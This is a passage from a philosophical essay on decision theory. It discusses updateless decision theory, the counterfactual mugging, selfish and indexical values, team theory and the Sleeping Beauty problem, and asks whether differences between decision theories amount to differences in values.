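Finally, some philosophers doubt that one standard applies to every choice. Spencer uses "rational monism" for the usual view that there is some quantity, such as the EDT score or the CDT score, that a choice must always maximize to be rational. He thinks an agent should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which rules out the EDT score, and should take the envelope in the Frustrater, which rules out the CDT score. His alternative, "rational pluralism", is that the right quantity varies from one occasion to another. On this view, quantities can be ranked from better to worse,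 and an agent should use the best one that can guide her in her situation. Spencer's argument depends on his verdicts about the two cases, and he acknowledges that committed defenders of EDT and CDT can reject one or the other, as they do.

Spencer treats credences and utilities as real features of an agent's psychology and varies only the standard he applies to them. If he is right, the same agent can choose by one quantity in Newcomb's problem and by another in the envelope case, while wanting money in the same way in both. A defender of the correspondence claim can say that this agent runs a single algorithm, which includes a step for selecting the quantity. But she must also say that the agent has different values from someone who always follows CDT, even though the two agents would be equally pleased to find $100 in a box.

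## Caring about outcomes that did not happen

EDT, CDT and FDT differ about what depends on an agent's act. In the forms described so far, they all start from her current credences, so a possibility she has ruled out no longer affects what she should do. In 2009 Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory* (UDT), under which such a possibility can still affect what she should do. A UDT agent works out which whole policy looked best before she had observed anything, then follows it in her current situation.

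If she has observed *o*, the rules compare as follows:

EDT: choose the act *a* with the highest expected utility given *a* and *o*.

UDT: choose the policy π with the highest expected utility given π alone, then do π(*o*).

A UDT agent still responds to what she learns. A sensible policy includes taking an umbrella when rain is forecast, so UDT agents and EDT agents usually act alike. They can differ when what an agent would do after one observation affects what happens to her if she observes something else.

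### The counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov described such a case in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if Omega predicts she would have paid on tails. The agent learns all this only after the coin has landed tails.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
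|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | (0.5 × 10,000) − (0.5 × 100) = $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Paying is the better policy before the toss, but afterward it only loses her $100. Under EDT and CDT she should refuse, and under UDT she should pay.

Nesov adds details to rule out the usual reasons for paying. Omega will never come back, so she can't be building a reputation. She couldn't have signed a contract in advance, because she didn't know about the offer. The coin is deterministic, so she can't tell herself that some other branch of reality contains a richer version of her.

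One commenter offers a more ordinary version. A company is selling the last two tickets in a draw for $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are away, so your friend Bob buys a ticket for you, picks the losing one and asks for his $100 back. Most people would probably repay him. But other commenters point out that you have a continuing friendship with Bob and want him to do such things again, so the example is weak evidence about Omega's case.

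An agent using UDT disregards what she has observed and chooses a whole policy. An early version left out the choice of a whole policy, and it went wrong in the following case. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and lets her choose $10 or $20, but she gets nothing unless she would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. If she expects that she would have taken $10 on tails, her best choice on heads is $10, and vice versa, so she can end up with only $10. An agent who compares whole policies sees that taking $20 either way is best.

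Both agents want money and give equal weight to the two ways the coin could have landed. Yet they use different algorithms and can make different choices. It is hard to find anything that one values and the other doesn't.

### Putting a weight on the other branch

We can describe an agent's willingness to pay Omega as one of her values. Suppose that after the coin lands tails, she gives weight 1 to what actually happens and weight *w* to what would have happened if it had landed heads. Paying costs her $100 and gains her $10,000 × *w*, so she pays if *w* is above 0.01. If the prize were only $101, she would pay only if *w* were above 100/101, or about 0.99.

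An EDT agent behaves as if *w* were 0, and a UDT agent as if it were 1. An agent could also be in between, and care a little about how things would have gone. Suppose *w* is 0.5 and the prize is $150. Before the toss, this agent cares equally about both ways the coin might land, so a policy of paying is worth (0.5 × 150) − (0.5 × 100) = $25 to her, and she would commit to it. After tails, the prize counts for only *w* × 150 = $75, less than the $100 payment, so she refuses.

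Such an agent is *dynamically inconsistent*, meaning that she would commit in advance to a choice she won't want to make when the time comes. The same is true of someone who sets an alarm for six and turns it off when it rings. Only a weight of 1 avoids the problem for every prize.

However, the weight doesn't explain why a CDT agent refuses. Omega has to examine the agent at some point to make its prediction, so we can ask her to commit herself at three different times:

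| When we ask her to commit | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Omega examines her | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| After that, but before she sees the coin | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| After she sees tails | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

In the middle row, heads and tails are both still possible for the CDT agent, and she cares equally about both. She refuses because committing now can't affect an examination that has already happened. So even if she gave full weight to the heads branch after seeing tails, she wouldn't pay. An EDT agent who gave that branch enough weight would pay if she took her paying as evidence of what Omega predicted.

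In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the funder Open Philanthropy, Scott Garrabrant suggests classifying decision theories by three independent questions: whether the agent identifies with her algorithm or with a physical object, whether she reasons as in CDT or as in EDT, and whether she is updateless. Joe Carlsmith asks for a case that distinguishes updateless agents from agents who evaluate policies but still update, and Abram Demski gives the counterfactual mugging. A difference in branch weights could therefore replace at most the last of these three distinctions.

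### Can people value what might have been?

Caring about something that didn't happen may seem absurd. The economist Paul Samuelson argued that since a coin can't land both heads and tails, what we would get if it landed heads shouldn't "contaminate" our choice about what to get if it lands tails. The philosopher John Broome likewise asked how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does.

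*Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015) argues that people reasonably care about outcomes that did not happen. In one example, a hospital has a single kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have an equal right to it. Many people think a fair lottery is better than giving the kidney directly to either patient, because whoever dies will at least have had a chance. But in standard expected utility theory, a fair lottery between two outcomes is worth the average of their utilities, so it can't be better than both.

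They explain a simplified version of the Allais paradox in the same way. An agent draws one of 100 tickets and receives a prize that depends on the lottery she has chosen:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | £0 | £2,500 | £2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | £0 | £2,500 | £0 |
| Lottery 4 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £0 |

Many people prefer Lottery 2 to Lottery 1 but Lottery 3 to Lottery 4. In each comparison, tickets 35–100 give the same prize in either lottery. If we ignore those tickets, the two comparisons are identical, so no utility function for money fits both preferences. One explanation is regret. Getting nothing in Lottery 1 is especially bad for people because they could have had £2,400 for certain, whereas someone who gets nothing in Lottery 3 would probably have got nothing in Lottery 4 too.

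Bradley and Stefánsson extend Jeffrey's decision theory so that an agent can attach value to combinations such as "Ann gets the kidney, but Bob would have got it if the coin had landed the other way". They also distinguish two ideas that Samuelson conflated. *Ethical actualism* is the view that only what actually happens matters. *Separability* requires an agent comparing two options to ignore the states in which they have the same result. They show that neither implies the other and that expected utility maximization requires both. They think it is unreasonable to demand either of everyone, so they conclude that a rational agent need not maximize expected utility. Stefánsson (2015) classes this approach as a form of "modal consequentialism", the view that the value of actual outcomes often depends on what could have been.

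We could describe someone who pays Omega as preferring "I lose $100, and would have won $10,000 on heads" to "I keep my $100, and would have won nothing". Some choices would contradict this description, so it isn't trivial. For example, no weight on the outcome that didn't happen fits an agent who pays when the prize is $101 but refuses when it is $10,000.

But in Bradley and Stefánsson's examples, what might have happened affects how good the actual outcome is. The regret in the lottery would be a real feeling, and Bob really did have a chance of getting the kidney. The agent who pays Omega may get no satisfaction from knowing that she would have won, and nobody in the actual world is better off. She could still value what would have happened on heads for its own sake, but the payment alone doesn't show that she does.

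We can learn more from how she would respond to news unrelated to her choices. Suppose someone tosses a coin, it lands tails, and she then finds out that on heads she would have received a fortune regardless of what she did. If she gave the heads branch a weight of 1, she would be as pleased as if she had received the money. Most people would be indifferent or annoyed. An agent could react as most people do and still pay Omega, because she has resolved to follow whichever policy has the best results on average. Both agents would pay, but for different reasons, and only the one pleased by the news has an unusual value.

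A third explanation is that the agent doubts what she has seen. If she has a credence of 0.02 that the coin really landed heads and that she will still receive the prize, her expected gain from paying is (0.02 × 10,000) − (0.98 × 100) = $102. As with the farmers who planted the same crops, we can't tell from her choice alone whether she has an unusual belief or an unusual concern.

### Selfishness as a change in what one cares about

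Some people who discuss UDT explain its difference from EDT by what the EDT agent does. They think it is unusual that she *stops* caring about the heads branch when she sees the coin.

Suppose that at seven, Anna thinks a bell has an even chance of ringing at eight. If she has to stub her toe later in one of the two cases, she doesn't mind which. Once the bell has rung, she would much rather stub it in the case where the bell stayed silent. The obvious explanation is that her values have stayed the same. She has always cared about what really happens to her, and she has now learned which case is real.

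But suppose that a machine duplicates Anna at seven and sends the two copies to different cities, where the bell will ring in only one. Just before the duplication, she cares equally about both of the people who will wake up. When one copy hears the bell, she learns where she is, and this makes her care far more about herself than about the other copy, although both are equally real. We could say that she always cared about "me" and that the word now refers to a different person, but her preferences about the two copies have still changed.

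On this view, the agent at first cares about how she would do on both heads and tails, but after seeing tails she cares only about the person who saw tails. She is like a creature whose goals change every midnight, so that it tries to create art on Monday and happiness on Tuesday. On Monday it has a reason to prevent the change, but it isn't irrational to pursue happiness once Tuesday comes. Similarly, the agent who has seen tails isn't necessarily making a mistake if she refuses to pay Omega. UDT is then the right theory for agents who still care about outcomes that did not happen.

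Whether the agent should pay also depends on whether she is selfish. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by running a detailed simulation, so that an agent who sees tails has a credence of 1/2 that she is in the simulation and the coin really landed heads. If she wants money for a charity, she should pay even on EDT. In the simulation, her payment means that the real person receives $10,000 to give away, so paying is worth (0.5 × 10,000) − (0.5 × 100) = $4,950. If she cares only about her own experiences, the real person's prize doesn't benefit her, and she should refuse.

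In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai considers three ways to design a selfish agent:

- Its utility could depend on what it perceives, such as a reward signal.
- Its utility could depend on the state of the world and include, from the start, a detailed description of the agent it should favour.
- It could begin by caring about everyone, and after each observation stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

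The first and third agents refuse to pay Omega, and both have a reason to redesign themselves. The second is stable, but humans can't have begun that way, because nobody is born with a detailed self-description in their brain. A commenter replies that an agent doesn't need a description if it can point to itself. For example, a number in a computer's memory can refer to a position in a file on that computer, and will refer to different data if someone moves it to another machine. This explains how the brain could represent selfish values, but it doesn't remove the instability. In an example from the same discussion, a selfish person is about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 for the other copy. Before the copying, the person wants that copy to choose the 2 units, but the copy will also be selfish and will choose the 1 unit for itself.

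Dai asks what people like this should do about it. They could freeze their selfish values as they are now, so that their concern narrows no further. Or they could decide that the narrowing was a mistake and rewind their values to an earlier stage. But someone who rewinds to before she had observed anything is no longer selfish.

This is a better case for treating a difference in decision theory as a difference in values than anything in Newcomb's problem, where giving an EDT agent new wants did not turn her into a CDT agent who wants money. What the agent wants after she sees the coin may be exactly what separates EDT from UDT. This claim doesn't cover the middle row of the table, though, where CDT and EDT agents with the same concerns choose differently.

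### Whether a later self is bound by an earlier one

Anthony DiGiovanni defends agents who refuse, and his defense does not claim that their values have changed. He adopts the philosopher Brian Hedden's *time-slice rationality*, on which what is rational for an agent at a given time depends on her perspective then. Her earlier self matters only as another agent she may need to coordinate with. The two usually share most of their values, but they have different evidence, and neither has the authority to decide for both.

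DiGiovanni applies this to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor has put a million dollars in the large box only if it expects the agent to leave the small one. According to UDT, the agent should take only the large box, even though she can see money in the small one. DiGiovanni accepts that before she sees the boxes, she should bind herself to doing this if she can. But he argues that intending to leave the small box doesn't bind her to leaving it. Once she sees what is in the boxes, she gains nothing by leaving the small one, and her earlier plan doesn't oblige her to, just as one person's support for a social norm doesn't oblige everyone else to follow it.

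One objection is that people rely on their earlier intentions all the time, for instance when they decide to go to the gym and then go. DiGiovanni replies that in such cases the later self usually has no relevant new information, or has reasons of its own to carry on. Someone who has promised to keep a secret will feel bad if she tells it, but it is much harder to imagine feeling bad about taking a second box of money.

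A related objection starts from a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a woman dying in the desert and will rescue her only if he predicts that she will pay him when they reach the city. Carlsmith notes that she would gladly fit herself with a bomb that would blow off her arm if she didn't pay, and asks why she shouldn't just pay without the bomb. DiGiovanni answers by imagining that the woman's mother, who wants her to survive as much as she does, meets them in the city, and that the driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that the mother burn $5. The mother has no reason to do so, since her daughter is already safe. On the time-slice view, the rescued woman is in the same position as her mother and has no reason to pay either.

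If DiGiovanni is right, an agent can want different things done before and after she looks at the boxes without changing her values. This counts against treating every such conflict as a change in values. But whether her values change also depends on what we count as part of them. If she values money in any world that might have been real, her later self has a reason to leave the small box. If she values it only in the world she is actually in, her earlier and later selves can share that value and disagree because they have different evidence. DiGiovanni's description and the one about narrowing concern therefore fit the same agent. They differ on whether "the world I am actually in" refers to one object of concern or to a new one each time she learns something.

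Choosing act by act can also leave an agent worse off even when she learns nothing along the way. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses a case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that all the offers take two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which lowers her utility by 10. No single piece determines whether she takes finitely or infinitely many. So if her choices are independent of one another, taking each piece raises her utility whatever she does about the rest. She takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9.

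If Eve could bind herself to stop after ten pieces, she would get about 0.999 and stay in Eden. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that this shows how useful it is to be able to bind oneself, rather than a fault in standard decision theory. Meacham rejects this defence and distinguishes two things people might mean by binding. An agent may have an extra option that takes her straight to the result of a plan, or she may have the willpower to carry out whatever plan she makes. Willpower wouldn't help an agent who always follows standard decision theory, because she would only plan to do what that theory recommends.

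Meacham describes a "cohesive" decision theory, in which an agent always follows the comprehensive strategy that looked best from her original point of view. It is close to UDT, although it doesn't treat the agent as an algorithm and has both evidential and causal versions. He uses it mainly to show that not every decision rule leads to disaster for agents who can't bind themselves. A cohesive Eve could take ten pieces and refuse the eleventh, even though it would add a little to her utility.

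Branch weights can't explain Eve's refusal. Nobody has tossed a coin and she has ruled nothing out, so there is no unrealized branch for her to care about. She seems to want apples and Eden exactly as much as the Eve who gets expelled, but she chooses a plan for all the pieces, while the expelled Eve decides on each piece separately.

### Are acts and policies separate questions?

Some philosophers think that UDT doesn't really conflict with EDT or CDT, because UDT identifies the best policy and the other two identify the best act. On their view, an agent who sees tails can truthfully say that paying is the best policy and refusing is the best act.

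Defenders of UDT have offered two arguments against this truce. The first is that a decision problem should include an account of how the agent came to face it. We should be able to take any decision procedure, put it into the problem, and calculate what happens. This isn't always possible. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is supposed to be strong evidence of the lesion. But if everyone in the population follows CDT, they all smoke whether or not they have the lesion, so smoking isn't evidence of it. It would be unfair to criticize CDT agents for how they act on statistics that can't be true of them.

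The counterfactual mugging passes this test. Whatever procedure the agent uses, Omega can work out what the agent would do on tails, toss the coin, and pay or collect accordingly. Agents who pay on tails gain $4,950 on average, while agents who refuse gain nothing. If a good procedure is one that does well on average in problems like this, paying is better than refusing.

But this average includes the cases where the coin lands heads. An agent who has seen tails and cares only about the actual world can ask why those cases should count. DiGiovanni objects in the same way to the argument that leaving the small box is the policy that makes the most money. That policy makes the most money from the perspective of someone who hasn't yet seen the boxes, and the dispute is about whether the agent should take that perspective.

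A variant of the mugging is meant to avoid this complaint. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who always pays gets $9,900 for certain, and one who always refuses gets nothing, so refusing looks bad from every perspective. Yet an EDT agent could pay without caring about the other branch. Because the two situations are so similar, her paying on heads is good evidence that she would have paid on tails. She therefore expects to receive the $10,000 in the actual world. The variant is more of a problem for CDT agents, who can't take this evidence into account.

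The second argument starts from how agents in nature are organized. An animal's heart pumps blood to its muscles, and its teeth suit the food that its legs carry it towards. These parts belong to one agent because they serve common purposes, and an agent's decisions at different times should do the same. If a person gives something up in the evening to restrain her morning self, then gives something up in the morning to escape that restraint, her two selves are behaving more like two agents, and a theory should not recommend this.

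This argument is more persuasive, but it allows an exception that weakens the case for paying. An agent may be uncertain about what matters as well as about the facts. If she cares only about the real world, she learns which of two possible people's money she should care about when she finds out how the coin landed. Refusing to pay is then consistent with the purpose she had all along. People who make the argument accept that an agent could be like this. At one extreme, she treats every fact as relevant to what matters and should act in line with EDT, and at the other, she is certain from the start about what matters and should act in line with UDT. So even under this argument against the truce, the right answer depends partly on what the agent cares about.

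### How far back should an agent go?

UDT requires a prior. In the exchange with Open Philanthropy, Demski calls the choice of prior a basic problem for UDT and asks whether realistic agents have a prior or only a series of roughly coherent beliefs.

The choice can affect whether she should pay. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagines another being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have *refused* Omega. Suppose that before meeting either being, an agent thinks she will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. Paying is then worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) as a policy, and refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33. Under UDT, she should stick to the better policy even after Omega appears and she knows that she won't meet No-mega.

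It is also unclear how much she should pretend not to know. Omega could replace the coin with a distant digit of pi and ask for money if the digit is odd. Before she works out the digit, odd and even seem equally likely, so a policy of paying looks good. But once she knows the digit is odd, she also knows it could never have been even. If she should still pay, it is unclear whether she should also pay in a bet on whether there are infinitely many primes, or on whether 1 + 1 = 3, though few people would give up everything they own because of what would have happened if 1 + 1 had been 3.

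The same question arises for her utility function. UDT's defenders have usually assumed that it is fixed from the beginning. But if an agent imagines herself knowing so little that she doesn't know who she is, it is odd for her to know exactly what she wants. One proposal is for this earlier agent to choose a policy that suits the whole range of utility functions she might turn out to have.

Suppose one agent wants only paperclips and another wants only lollipops. One item will turn out to be easy to make and the other hard, with equal chances either way. Each agent can make 10 of the easy item or 1 of the hard one. If they work separately, each expects (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 1) = 5.5 of the item she wants. If they agree to make only the easy item, each has an even chance of getting 20, so she expects 10. Someone who doesn't yet know which of these agents she will be should want them to keep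 to this agreement, even though one of them will end up with nothing.

To extend this to other cases, she would have to compare how much each outcome matters to different possible versions of herself, and there is no agreed way to do that. UDT would then be closer to an ethical theory, since an agent would need a view about whose interests count, and by how much, to apply it. That view looks much more like a value than the rule "maximize expected utility" does.

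### Would reflection lead to one decision theory?

We might expect intelligent agents to converge on a decision theory if the choice between rival theories is a factual question, but to keep disagreeing, however long they think, if it is partly a matter of taste. One way to investigate is to ask what agents would do if they could rewrite their own decision procedures.

A CDT agent would pay to bind herself before Newcomb's predictor examines her. Likewise, she has a reason to rewrite herself if she expects to meet predictors, but she evaluates the rewrite by what it would cause. Suppose she rewrites herself on Tuesday, after one predictor examined her on Monday and before another examines her on Wednesday. Each predictor has its own pair of boxes, and she will choose from both pairs on Friday.

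| | A CDT agent rewrites herself to | An EDT agent rewrites herself to |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's predictor | Take both boxes | Take one box |
| Wednesday's predictor | Take one box | Take one box |

The rewrite can cause Wednesday's predictor to fill its opaque box, because that predictor will examine the new program. It can't affect what Monday's predictor has already done, so the CDT agent instructs her successor to take both of Monday's boxes. An EDT agent instead becomes someone who takes only Monday's opaque box, because deciding on Tuesday to do so is good evidence that Monday's predictor foresaw it.

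The same distinction applies to twins. If a CDT agent rewrites herself and someone then copies the new program, the copies can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, because the original can cause both to do so. She won't arrange to cooperate with a twin who left long ago for a distant galaxy, because neither can cause the other to cooperate, even if both are rewriting themselves at the same moment and thinking the same thoughts. So the CDT agent's successor is neither a CDT agent nor an FDT agent, since it cooperates only when the other party's behaviour depends causally on the rewrite.

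Dai's third selfish agent, which stops caring about people who haven't made the same observations it has, behaves similarly. If it could rewrite itself, it would freeze its current concerns so that they didn't narrow again, and it would then pay Omega in future muggings. But if it has already seen tails, it wouldn't pay in the current mugging, because it no longer cares about the person who would have seen heads.

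In a LessWrong discussion of what follows from this, one participant thinks that decision theories are more like values than like beliefs about the world, because there is no reason to expect all sufficiently intelligent beings to adopt the same one. He points out that CDT agents and EDT agents rewrite themselves into different kinds of agent. Another participant doubts this and asks whether greater intelligence reliably leads agents to cooperate with copies of themselves. The first replies that it does so only when the commitment causally affects what the copy does.

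The second participant accepts that agents won't all converge, but thinks the same is true of beliefs. Two people who start with different priors converge only under certain conditions. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 90% of the time. One person begins with a credence of 0.01 that it is biased, and another with a credence of 0. If it lands heads 20 times in a row, the evidence favours bias by a factor of (0.9/0.5)^20, or about 127,000. The first person becomes more than 99.9% confident that the coin is biased, while the second person's credence stays at 0. The second participant suspects that decision theories also fall into classes within which agents converge, and that most actual minds may belong to the same class. He admits that nobody has studied this properly. He adds that values aren't simply given, since people have to reason a lot to work out what they want.

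The comparison shows that a failure to converge doesn't by itself make something a value. If it did, the person who gives the biased coin no credence would just have unusual values. But the comparison is weaker in another respect, because observations can make different priors converge, and it is hard to say what observation would do this for decision theories. A CDT agent can watch a thousand one-boxers leave with a million dollars each and find that everything went as she predicted, so if she changes her mind, it will probably be because of an argument.

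How agents rewrite themselves also bears on the correspondence claim. When the CDT agent decides what to become, she judges the candidates by her present utilities. She discards part of her decision rule because a different rule would get her more money, but she would normally resist a rewrite that made her stop wanting money, since her successor would probably end up with less of it. If her values were her whole algorithm, she would be giving up some of her values in both cases, and it would be hard to explain why she welcomes one change and resists the other.

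The rule isn't entirely like a tool, however, because she uses it to judge its own replacements, which is why her successor still takes both of Monday's boxes. Dai thinks humans also ask whether their decision theory is correct, rather than only applying it to itself and adopting whatever it recommends. We do this using a kind of philosophical judgement that nobody knows how to describe precisely. A person who has always reasoned as a CDT agent could therefore conclude that she was wrong about Monday's predictor too, even though rewriting herself by her old rule would never have led her to that conclusion.

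## Agents that see only part of the world

Two people who want the same thing may need to decide in different ways, because each knows something the other doesn't. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied such cases in what they called *team theory*. Radner (2018) defines a team as a group of decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. Team theory lies between the theory of individual choice, which has one decision-maker, and game theory, in which the players' interests can conflict.

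### One payoff, two decision rules

Dora and Ella are sisters who make stools in a shared workshop. All their profits go into one account, and both want it to grow as fast as possible. Each morning they go to markets in different towns, where each gets one offer for a stool. The offer is £24 or £40, with equal probability, and Dora's offer is independent of Ella's. One stool costs £10 to make, but a second on the same day costs £30 because of overtime. Each sister must accept or refuse her offer before they can talk to each other.

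| Dora accepts | Ella accepts | Average daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Only £40 | Only £40 | (1/4 × £40) + (1/2 × £30) = £25 |
| Any offer | Any offer | £32 + £32 − £40 = £24 |
| Any offer | Only £40 | (£32 − £10) + 1/2 × (£40 − £30) = £27 |

The last row is the best they can do, apart from swapping roles. Since Dora always sells a stool, Ella's always costs £30, so Ella should refuse £24. Ella sells a stool only half the time, so Dora's adds £20 to their costs on average, and Dora should accept £24. (If they could phone each other, they would average £28.50.)

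On a day when both customers offer £24, one sister should accept and the other refuse. They have the same goal, the same beliefs about the markets and the same observation, but they follow different rules, and they would earn less if they followed the same one. This looks like a clear case of agents with the same values using different algorithms, which would refute the identity and correspondence claims but not the determination claim.

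### Whose policy is the joint policy?

A defender of the correspondence claim can reply that the sisters have the same algorithm, because "If you are Dora, accept any offer; if you are Ella, accept only £40" is a single plan. If each sister knows the whole plan and checks which sister she is, they differ only in what they observe, like the two drivers with different maps.

This is a good reply if both sisters know the whole plan, but members of a team needn't know it. Pratt and Zeckhauser describe teams whose members follow strategies set by a central authority, which works out what information everyone is likely to have and specifies what each member should do with it. Suppose the sisters' mother did this and told each daughter only her own rule. Neither daughter would then have the joint policy, though their desire for the account to grow might be as strong as before.

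The mother's aims could also differ from her daughters'. *Incentives in Teams* considers organizations in which the payoff reflects the preferences of the person in charge. If Dora and Ella worked only for their wages, their joint policy would be good evidence of their mother's aims but poor evidence of their own.

One could instead say that the joint policy belongs to neither sister. On this view, people who can't communicate can base a shared procedure on whatever they all know about one another, and each can let that procedure influence what she does. That seems a fair description of a plan two sisters agree on over breakfast. But if the plan belongs to neither sister, it can't be what makes up either one's values.

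We can't infer Ella's goal from her own rule either. A stranger who works alone, keeps her own profits and pays £30 to make any stool would also accept £40 for one and refuse £24. We could tell them apart by letting both know that Dora is ill and won't be selling anything. Ella's stool would then cost only £10, so she would accept £24, while the stranger would still refuse it.

If Ella can adjust in this way, the adjustment is part of her algorithm. A defender might therefore say that the sisters' algorithms are alike in the respects that matter for values, since each would adjust to news about the other to increase their joint profit. This is plausible, but it means that only some parts of an algorithm matter for values, as people who treat values as a component already believe.

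### Identical code with opposed aims

The determination claim faces the opposite problem. Suppose two machines run identical code that directs each to get all the resources it can for "this agent". The machines compete for ten units of ore in a *zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss.

In a discussion beneath the essay *Why you must maximize expected utility*, two people disagree about machines like these. One thinks that the machines are, in a reasonable sense, trying to steer the future in the same direction, because they run the same algorithm. The other thinks that agents who steer in the same direction should get the same payoff whatever they do, as Dora and Ella would. On this view, the code is a function that gives a direction once we specify which machine "this agent" is, rather than a direction itself. If the code referred instead to "any agent running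 this program", the two machines would be a team.

Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1977) distinguishes a word's *character* from its *content*. The character is the word's fixed meaning, which for "I" is roughly the rule that it refers to whoever is speaking. The content is what the word contributes on a particular occasion. Kaplan imagines identical twins, Castor and Pollux, raised in such similar conditions that their psychological states match exactly. Each sincerely says "My brother was born before I was." Castor is right and Pollux is wrong, so they believe different things, although their sentences have the same character. Kaplan concludes that two people in the same cognitive state will almost inevitably disagree about something.

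The machines' goal likewise has one character and two contents. Machine 1 succeeds when Machine 1 has the ore, and Machine 2 succeeds when Machine 2 has it. Preferences like these, whose content depends on who holds them, are called *indexical preferences*.

If we replaced the pronoun in each machine's code with that machine's name, the programs would no longer be identical. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, makes this point about two nationalists who live in different countries and both believe "my country right or wrong". Their beliefs are alike only if we keep the word "my".

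Names also work differently from pronouns. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, John Perry recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with a torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped to look in his own cart only when he came to believe "*I* am making a mess". The belief that John Perry was making a mess wouldn't explain why he stopped, unless he also believed that he was John Perry. Similarly, a machine instructed to "get ore for Machine 1" needs information about whether it is Machine 1 before it can determine whose ore to defend.

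### Do the two machines want the same thing?

Perry's solution is to distinguish a belief state from what someone believes by being in it. Everyone who thinks "I am making a mess" is in the same belief state, which is why they all look in their carts, but each believes that a different person is making a mess. If we treat wanting the same way, the machines are in the same state but want different things.

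Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, describes such cases differently. He discusses Perry's example of Heimson, a madman who thinks he is the philosopher David Hume. Heimson's head might match Hume's in every way relevant to his beliefs. Lewis thinks we say what people believe mainly to describe the states of their heads and how those states affect what they do, so he concludes that Heimson and Hume believe the same thing. Each ascribes to himself the property of being Hume, which only Hume has, so Hume is right and Heimson is wrong.

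Lewis extends this to desire. He imagines two gods who know every fact about what their world is like and want to live in exactly that world. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows or much cares which god he is. If one of them came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want something more than he did before, but he wouldn't want the world to be any different. So he would want a property for himself. On this account, both machines want the same property, that of owning all the ore, and they fight because only one of them can have it.

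Lewis notes that decision theory hardly has to change to allow for this. We assign a utility to each pair of a possible world and an individual in it:

| | Utility for Machine 1 | Utility for Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 gets all the ore | 10 | 0 |
| Machine 2 gets all the ore | 0 | 10 |

The code in effect contains the whole table, and each machine acts on its own column. If an agent's values are the whole table, the two machines have the same values and are consistent with the determination claim. If an agent's values are only its own column, the machines have opposite values but the same algorithm, so all three claims are false.

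Anyone who thinks that values are the algorithm should choose the table, because an algorithm, like the state of Heimson's head, doesn't depend on which individual has it. This view is consistent, and it also handles the exact duplicates who each want the last slice of cake. But it makes knowing someone's values less useful for telling whether they will help or oppose us, which is often why we ask. On this account, two agents with identical values can fight to the death, and they would need to bargain with each other just as agents with different values do.

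If we choose the columns, the match between values and algorithms also fails in the other direction. A man and his mother both want him to get a job, but he practises for the interview while she irons his shirt. In a passage Kaplan quotes, Perry points out that if you and I both believe that a bear is about to attack me, I roll up in a ball and you run for help.

Not everyone accepts that these attitudes are special. Ninan, in *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*, reports that most philosophers think they are, but finds the literature not completely clear. De Ponte discusses Perry's response to Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who deny that essential indexicality exists. The machines are a problem for the determination claim whoever is right, because nobody disputes that identical programs can compete for the same ore.

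### The Sleeping Beauty bet

An agent can also be unsure where or when she is. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday. If the coin landed heads, they then put her back to sleep until the experiment ends. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that makes her forget Monday, and wake her again on Tuesday. Each time she wakes, she can't tell whether it is Monday or Tuesday.

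People disagree about how confident Beauty should be in tails when she wakes. "Halfers" say 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake up and so has learned nothing new. "Thirders" say 1/3 for heads and 2/3 for tails, because two of the three awakenings she could be in follow tails, and she can't tell the three apart.

Suppose that each time she wakes, someone offers her a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Armstrong asks what price she would have wanted, on Sunday, to pay for it. Call the price *x*. On heads, she buys one ticket and loses *x*. On tails, she buys two and makes 1 − *x* on each. If she cares about her total winnings, buying is worth:

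1/2 × 2(1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x* = 1 − (3/2)*x*

So she should pay anything up to 2/3 of a pound. If she thinks of Monday's Beauty and Tuesday's Beauty as two people and cares about their average winnings, buying is worth:

1/2 × (1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x* = 1/2 − *x*

So she should pay no more than 1/2. Both calculations give tails a probability of 1/2 and differ only in what she cares about. But someone who saw her pay 65p might well conclude that she was a thirder.

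Beauty's price also depends on whether she thinks of herself as deciding about one ticket or two. A follower of CDT counts only the ticket in front of her, because buying it doesn't cause her to buy another. A follower of EDT counts both, because on tails she will almost certainly make the same choice each time. Her highest price is then:

| | Credence of 1/2 in tails | Credence of 2/3 in tails |
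|---|---|---|
| Counts only this ticket | 1/2 | 2/3 |
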